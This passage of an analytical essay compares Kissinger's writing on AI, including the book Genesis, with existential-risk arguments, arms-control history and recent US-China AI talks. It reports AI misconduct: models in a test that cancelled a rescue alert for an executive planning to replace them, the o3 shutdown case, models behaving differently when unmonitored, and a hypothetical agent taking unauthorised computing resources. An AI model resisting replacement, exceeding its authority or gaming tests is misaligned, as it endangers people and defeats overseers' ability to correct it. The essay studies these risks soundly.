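Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were too modest. In a TIME article that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track every advanced chip sold, lower the permitted amount of computing power over time, and be willing to use air strikes to destroy data centres that broke the rules. Smaller systems could continue, so "abolish" is an exaggeration, but the charge about sovereignty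 fits this plan best, because a state that accepted it would let others decide what it could build and bomb its data centres if it disobeyed.

Marcus's plan is the closest to Kissinger and Allison's. In The Economist in April 2023, he and the researcher Anka Reuel proposed a neutral, non-profit international agency to find technical and governance solutions, with support from governments, companies and universities. Unlike the 1946 authority, which would have owned the world's bombs, the agency would not own the world's AI. Kissinger and Allison also end their essay by calling for an international agency, modelled on an inspection body. The main difference is that they would begin with Washington and Beijing and build the agency later.

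### Whether great powers give up threatening technologies

These dismissals rest on Kissinger and Allison's claim that no great power that feared a rival's use of a new technology has ever "forgone developing that technology for itself". Two of the best counterexamples come from Kissinger's years as national security adviser.

One is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the essay itself praises. Each superpower feared that missile defences would let the other attack without suffering retaliation. They agreed to allow only two defensive sites each, later reduced to one, and not to develop defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The sacrifice was partial, because both sides already had the basic technology and continued their research. But they gave up whole classes of weapon that each had feared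 in the other's hands, and they could do so because the limits were mutual.

The other case began in November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. American officials thought that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent, and that perfecting a cheap means of mass killing would mostly help weaker countries. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

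Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban shows the danger of trusting a rival, but the ban still had some value. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that such conventions matter even when states violate them, since few governments now admit to having biological weapons and scientists cannot openly work on them. Keeping its word also did not make the United States less safe, because it could still deter an attack by other means.

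Kissinger and Allison's "never" is therefore too strong. A more defensible claim is that great powers do not unilaterally give up a technology they think their survival depends on. This is an argument against asking one country to stop AI alone, but a much weaker one against the mutual halt Yudkowsky asked for.

The two cases also differ in how easy the cheating was to detect. American satellites spotted a large radar in Siberia that broke the missile treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation. The biological programme stayed hidden for years because it looked like civilian research and the treaty had no inspectors. AI has features of both. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it is large and uses a great deal of electricity, but a better training method can spread in a conversation.

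### Why a state might abstain for its own sake

Existential-risk writers also dispute how Kissinger and Allison describe the choice. In an ordinary arms race, each country does better by building the weapon, whatever its rival does, but that is no longer true if the builder might lose control of it. In a 2023 TIME essay, Katja Grace, who studies the risks of advanced AI, compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints for the riches may drown everyone, including themselves.

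Suppose a government believes that losing control of AI would be ten times as bad as winning the race to build it would be good. If its rival is not building it, the government should also abstain once it puts the chance of losing control above 1 in 11, because the expected loss then exceeds the expected gain. It would not need a treaty or concern for other countries to reach that decision.

But if the rival is building anyway, abstaining gives a government little protection, because the rival's machine could also escape. Abstaining also adds the danger of losing the race. Each government will therefore want to stop only if it believes the other will. So the existential-risk argument weakens the objection about sovereignty but makes verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, even more important.

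It also depends on leaders believing in the danger. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 1% will want to build AI, and so will one that trusts its own engineers and fears only the other side's. Kissinger and Allison write that Soviet and American leaders restrained themselves once they saw that their own nation would be the first victim of a nuclear war. They do not make the same argument about losing control of AI, although *Genesis* later says that no AGI would be better than a misaligned one.

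### Sabotage, treaties and the problem of verification

In March 2025 Schmidt, one of Kissinger's co-authors, combined these two ways of thinking in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country racing for superintelligence threatens all the others, whether it succeeds and dominates them or fails and loses control. It argues that rivals will therefore sabotage the project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to deter any country from trying. They also propose strict controls on chips to keep the technology from terrorists.

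The strategy starts from the existential-risk premise and applies Kissinger's remedy. It also accepts attacks on data centres, the most criticised part of Yudkowsky's article, but as a threat between rivals rather than a way to enforce a treaty. Its weakness is that a training run gives much less warning than a missile launch. A government would have to judge from outside when its rival was close to superintelligence, and could strike over a false alarm or wait too long.

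Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefers a treaty. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. Inspectors would track chips and check how they were used. McNamara had likewise suggested that governments could track AI chips as they track weapons-grade uranium. Tracking chips partly answers Kissinger and Allison's point that AI cannot be counted, but better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and research is harder to police than hardware. The researchers concede that technical progress could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

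In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They sought the ability to slow down, a more modest request than the 2023 letter's call for an immediate stop.

That same month, Dodge and Hochberg published a paper opposing all such agreements. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind, and because it expects to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They add that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no visible change for an inspector to detect. They want the United States instead to deny China chips, software and expertise, and to move as fast as possible itself. They say Claude wrote most of the section containing their case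 against verification.

The record of Soviet cheating makes their suspicion reasonable. The example of the versatile model is a strong argument against a treaty that limits how people use AI, but a weaker one against limits on training, which requires large numbers of chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where those chips go, and they admit that smugglers and cloud services already get around the export controls. More seriously, they cite the o3 shutdown experiment as a sign that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own", then recommend going faster without explaining how the United States would keep control.

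### Talks between the United States and China

Biden and Xi did meet near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks before Kissinger died. McNamara calls the result a "nebulous agreement" to hold more talks on AI. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), a commentary published in The Strategist that week, had expressed doubt that Washington could win China's help while US export controls were designed to keep China behind. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

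Scientists began talks without waiting for their governments. In October 2023, the month the Foreign Affairs essay appeared, Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio met leading Chinese researchers in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The meeting closely resembled the expert group that Kissinger and Allison wanted, and alignment researchers helped to run it.

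Official talks resumed after a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued the talks for their insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is almost the opposite of what Dodge and Hochberg feared. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also planned to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,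 Bessent says* (2026).

These steps resemble the early part of Kissinger and Allison's plan, and the incident channel is close to what Kissinger suggested in 2022. None of the steps limits what either country may build. The international agency looks further away, because Trump said at the same Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

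## The book Genesis and the alignment of machines with human values

*Genesis*, published a year after Kissinger's death, covers alignment in more depth than any of his other work. The 2023 essay on ChatGPT argued for machines whose aims match human goals but included no method for building them. In *Genesis*, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt outline a possible method.

### Changing humans or changing machines

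The main question in the chapter on strategy, which Losey quotes in his review, is "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" Kissinger and his co-authors call the first course coevolution. Humans would keep up with machines by altering themselves, with brain-computer implants or, at the extreme, by creating a hereditary line of people designed to work with AI. The second is coexistence, in which humans stay as they are and make the machines fit human values.

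Kissinger and his co-authors think redesigning humans is dangerous. It could split humanity into "multiple lines, some infinitely more powerful than others" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). People who owed their intelligence to AI would also come to depend on it biologically and psychologically. They add that an upgrade might backfire and become a limitation. An implant designed for this year's machines, for example, could be useless with next year's and hard to remove. They object to "premature coevolution", so they don't rule out coevolution forever.

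To coexist with machines, humans need some idea of what they should keep. Kissinger and his co-authors start from dignity, in the sense of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, and conclude that humans must "retain and exercise the power of conscious choice". The appeal to Kant sounds like Kissinger, who wrote part of his undergraduate thesis on him. This standard requires more than safety, because people who let a kind and reliable machine make all their decisions might live well but would have given up conscious choice.

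### Rules in layers

Making machines more like humans raises the question of which humans they should resemble. Kissinger and his co-authors write that "no single culture should expect to dictate to another the morality" of the machines it relies on. A machine would therefore learn different legal, moral and religious rules for each country and, ideally, different rules for each user and situation, within some baseline constraints.

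The rules would come in layers, with international agreements at the top, then national laws, and so on down to local custom. Beneath the written rules, societies also have unwritten norms that people take for granted, which the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called doxa. Nobody could write all of these down, so machines would learn them by observing people, much as language models learned grammar from text without anyone teaching them the rules.

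The scheme probably comes more from Mundie than from Kissinger. In Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), Mundie says that he spent about four years thinking about how to govern AI and that the book draws on that work. The scheme's premise, that people disagree about good and evil, was already in Kissinger's 2018 essay.

Mundie has since developed the idea with the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. Friedman's *The one danger that should unite the US and China* describes a "trust adjudicator", a program inside every AI device that would check each action before the device carried it out. It would apply the country's written laws first and then doxa. In a small first experiment, Mundie and some colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries, and he thought the results were promising. The framework is now part of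 a research initiative at Stanford, according to the university's *Fireside chat with Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie*.

Friedman uses "doxa" differently from the book. In his column it means principles that all societies share, such as honesty and respect for life. Governments could agree on such a list more easily, but it would help less in hard cases, where societies share two principles and disagree about which matters more.

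### A medical assistant in two countries

Suppose hospitals in two countries use the same AI medical assistant. In the first country, the law gives every patient the right to a truthful prognosis. In the second, the law leaves disclosure to doctors, who by custom tell the family first and let them decide how much the patient hears. In each country, a woman with advanced cancer asks the assistant how long she has to live.

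The top layer doesn't settle the question if the only relevant international agreement tells hospitals to follow national law. In the first country, national law requires the assistant to answer, and doxa guides how it answers. If good doctors there begin by asking what the patient already knows, the assistant should too. In the second country, the law allows either course, so the assistant follows custom and speaks to the family. The same machine has behaved acceptably in both countries without anyone having to decide which country was right.

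But the woman in the second country asked a direct question, and the book also calls for rules that fit each user. If higher layers always take precedence, custom overrides her wish and she gets no answer. If the most specific rule always takes precedence, she gets her answer, but a user's wish could then also override a law. Someone has to set the order, and it is hard to say who if no culture may dictate to another. Mundie's adjudicator puts law before doxa, but the law here doesn't address her question. A treaty that promised every patient the truth would create a different conflict, between the top two layers.

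Learning custom by observation has its own problems. Doctors in the second country may tell patients that a tumour is an ulcer, and a machine that watched them would learn to do the same. The doctors' behaviour alone would not show whether patients accepted this custom or doctors merely found it convenient.

Customs also change. When the psychiatrist Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, a similar survey at another American hospital found that 97% preferred to tell them. A machine trained on medical practice in 1961 would have learned to withhold the diagnosis, and if enough doctors had relied on its advice, it might have slowed the change.

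### Knowing the rules and following them

Even if someone settled all these conflicts, the assistant could know what it ought to do and still not do it. A con artist, for example, understands trust well and uses that understanding to cheat people. Kissinger and his co-authors recognize this problem and write that training an AI to understand humans "and then sitting back and hoping that it respects us" is neither safe nor likely to work.

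This is an advance on the 2018 essay, which blamed the chatbot Tay's behaviour on a lack of context. It brings the book close to Bostrom's earlier argument in *Superintelligence* that a machine might understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it.

Friedman's column illustrates the danger with an experiment. Researchers working with Anthropic told leading AI models that an executive was about to replace them. In the scenario, the executive then lay unconscious in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the models could cancel the rescue alert. More than half cancelled it, although their instructions allowed them to cancel only false alarms. One model wrote that this was "a clear strategic necessity". The scenario was contrived, but the models were trained on much of the internet, which surely included the norm against letting people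 die. Friedman uses the experiment to argue for teaching machines moral reasoning, but it is also a reason to doubt that more knowledge of norms would be enough.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. Like the machines in *Genesis*, it learns by observing people, but its uncertainty also gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

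Suppose the medical assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that telling the woman her prognosis would do 10 units of good, and a 40% chance that it would do 10 units of harm. If it tells her, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it says nothing, the benefit is 0. If it asks whether she wants to know and tells her only if she does, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10, or 6, assuming that she knows what is good for her, so the assistant does best by letting her decide. For the same reason, a machine that is unsure whether its plan is good gains by letting a better-informed human switch it off.

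The incentive to ask shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If the assistant were 99% sure that telling her would do good, the expected benefit would be 9.8 without asking and 9.9 with asking, so even a small delay could outweigh the gain from asking. A machine that thought people often misjudge their own interests might also overrule them. Yudkowsky has objected that once a machine has learned everything it can about human preferences, it no longer has a reason to defer, and it may have learned them wrongly. In practice, nobody knows how to make sure that training produces a machine with Russell's objective. Still, Russell explains why the right kind of machine would accept correction, while the layered rules in *Genesis* provide no such reason.

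### Values written down by an AI company

Meanwhile, AI companies have written their own rules for machines. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. It is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover.

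Some of this resembles *Genesis*. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But the Model Spec also resolves conflicts through a chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both. If the hospital's software developer told the assistant to leave every prognosis to a doctor, the woman could not normally override that instruction.

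A company and its customer then settle the conflict between layers, whereas the book puts treaties and national laws at the top. In *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, a review for the journal American Diplomacy, Coleman calls the power of private companies perhaps the book's most compelling theme and says it raises the question of whether such companies are almost sovereign. A company that writes the rules for machines used worldwide fits that description.

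In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version much like the old one. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. The choice is difficult, for example, when a patient wants the truth but her family wants silence.

Writing values down also can't make a model hold them. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully follow the new Model Spec and that it is looking for better training methods, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The document is useful mainly because outsiders can check the models against it.

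### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

Testing a model before release may not show how it will behave when it isn't being monitored. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, a November 2025 essay for TIME, Schmidt writes that OpenAI and other researchers have documented models that behaved one way when monitored and another when they believed oversight had ended. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), treats audits before release as one part of oversight, along with monitoring models in use and investigating incidents.

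Suppose a hospital tested its assistant on 1,000 invented patients and it followed the rules every time. An assistant loyal to its patients would produce this result, but so would one with other aims that realised its developers would retrain it if it failed. If the second assistant suspected a test in 900 of the cases, only the other 100 would show how it behaved when it thought the patients were real.

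An honest model could recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would in real use, so recognising one is not itself a sign of hidden aims. But a deceptive model can get the same results, so testers can't conclude from good behaviour alone that a model is aligned. Monitoring real use gives better evidence of how a model behaves outside tests, but by then it may already have done harm.

### No AGI rather than a misaligned one

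In Genesis, Kissinger and his co-authors write that they would prefer a world with no AGI to a world with even one AGI that was not aligned with humans. Yudkowsky would agree. If nobody can yet establish that a machine is aligned, this preference looks like an argument against building AGI at all.

The interviewer for Marketplace put that to Mundie, who replied that a shutdown was "a lost cause" unless someone could guarantee that every actor had complied. This is a much stricter standard than he sets for his own plan. He wants countries with trusted AI to form a group that puts economic and political pressure on outsiders to "at least try to slow down" uncontrolled development. An incomplete halt could also slow development and give researchers more time. The book's stated preference for no AGI over a misaligned one also leaves open what chance of misalignment is acceptable. Someone who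 shares that preference might still accept a 5% chance for the sake of the benefits.

Mundie proposes using AI to govern AI because he sees no other way to keep it aligned in the long term. But the supervising AI would also have to be aligned. A weaker supervisor would be easier to check but also easier for a stronger AI to fool.

*Genesis* applies the same idea to relations between states. Kissinger and his co-authors expect several superintelligences rather than one, and Losey quotes their hope that "our strongest creations, acting as countervailing forces" could keep the peace better than humans do. This is Kissinger's balance of power, with machines in place of statesmen. Such a balance does not always protect weaker parties. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves by dividing up Poland. Superintelligent machines could likewise keep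 one another in check and still make agreements that harm humanity.

### Schmidt's version of Kissinger's worry

In his TIME essay, written for the second anniversary of Kissinger's death, Schmidt describes the danger mainly as a loss of control. He says three developments are converging: models that reason through problems step by step, agents that act on their own plans, and open-weight models that anyone can download and modify.

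Schmidt imagines a business owner who leaves an AI agent running overnight to improve a supply chain. The agent works out that it must keep running and get more computing power to finish the task. By morning it has taken far more of the company's resources than the owner authorised. This is an everyday example of instrumental convergence. A year earlier, Fortune (2024) reported Schmidt's view that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", and that people must make sure the AI can't stop them.

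The detailed argument about control is better credited to Schmidt than to Kissinger, although the title of the TIME essay attributes the worry to Kissinger. The essay quotes Kissinger only as saying that AI could be as consequential as nuclear weapons and less predictable. Schmidt's main examples, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, date from after Kissinger's death. Kissinger did say in 2023 that machines might soon refuse to be shut off, but he relied on scientists for that claim. The fears he raised most often were that people would accept answers they could not understand and that rival states would stumble into war.

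Schmidt also discloses that he has invested in Anthropic. His warning about open-weight models suits a company that keeps its models' weights private. The warning is still reasonable, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

### How readers received the book

Foreign-policy reviewers mostly read *Genesis* as a book about states and power. In *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, a review for The Spectator, Reiss (2025) finds the book most interesting when it imagines how hostile states might cooperate, but he doubts its proposals. He asks whether an international body that licensed AI facilities would share the benefits with members who used AI to crush dissent, and how it would punish cheats. He adds that even if the United States and China managed AI jointly, other countries might not accept a subordinate position forever.

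*Genesis* describes six possible outcomes of a race to superintelligence, which Ferguson repeats in his foreword. In the first, humanity loses control as rivals compete. Most of the others concern which states, companies, religious groups or smaller factions end up with power.

General reviewers were lukewarm. Kirkus Reviews found "astute if often oddball insights" in the book, and thought its long section on the problems of a life of leisure was ingenious but unlikely to cause much controversy. Publishers Weekly called the book a "warmed-over consideration" of how AI might change the world. The New York Journal of Books came closest to the concerns of alignment researchers because it considered the need to align AI with human values the book's key insight.

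A reviewer on an online forum popular with alignment researchers thought *Genesis* was right that AI is a very big deal, but found the book frustratingly vague. Its account of current AI was already out of date, perhaps because of the long delay between writing and publication. For example, it presented connecting a model's statements to reality as a current research priority, although many researchers already considered that problem largely solved.

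The same reviewer found it hard to tell whether Kissinger and his co-authors thought human extinction would be worse than the end of democracy. The answer affects what a government should do. Leaders who think defeat by a dictatorship would be as bad as extinction may accept a high risk of losing control of AI in order to win the race, while those who think extinction is far worse have more reason to slow down, even at some risk of falling behind.

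Despite these complaints, the reviewer considered the book somewhat important. It cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky without criticising them, and Kissinger's reputation might persuade political and military leaders to take their concerns more seriously.
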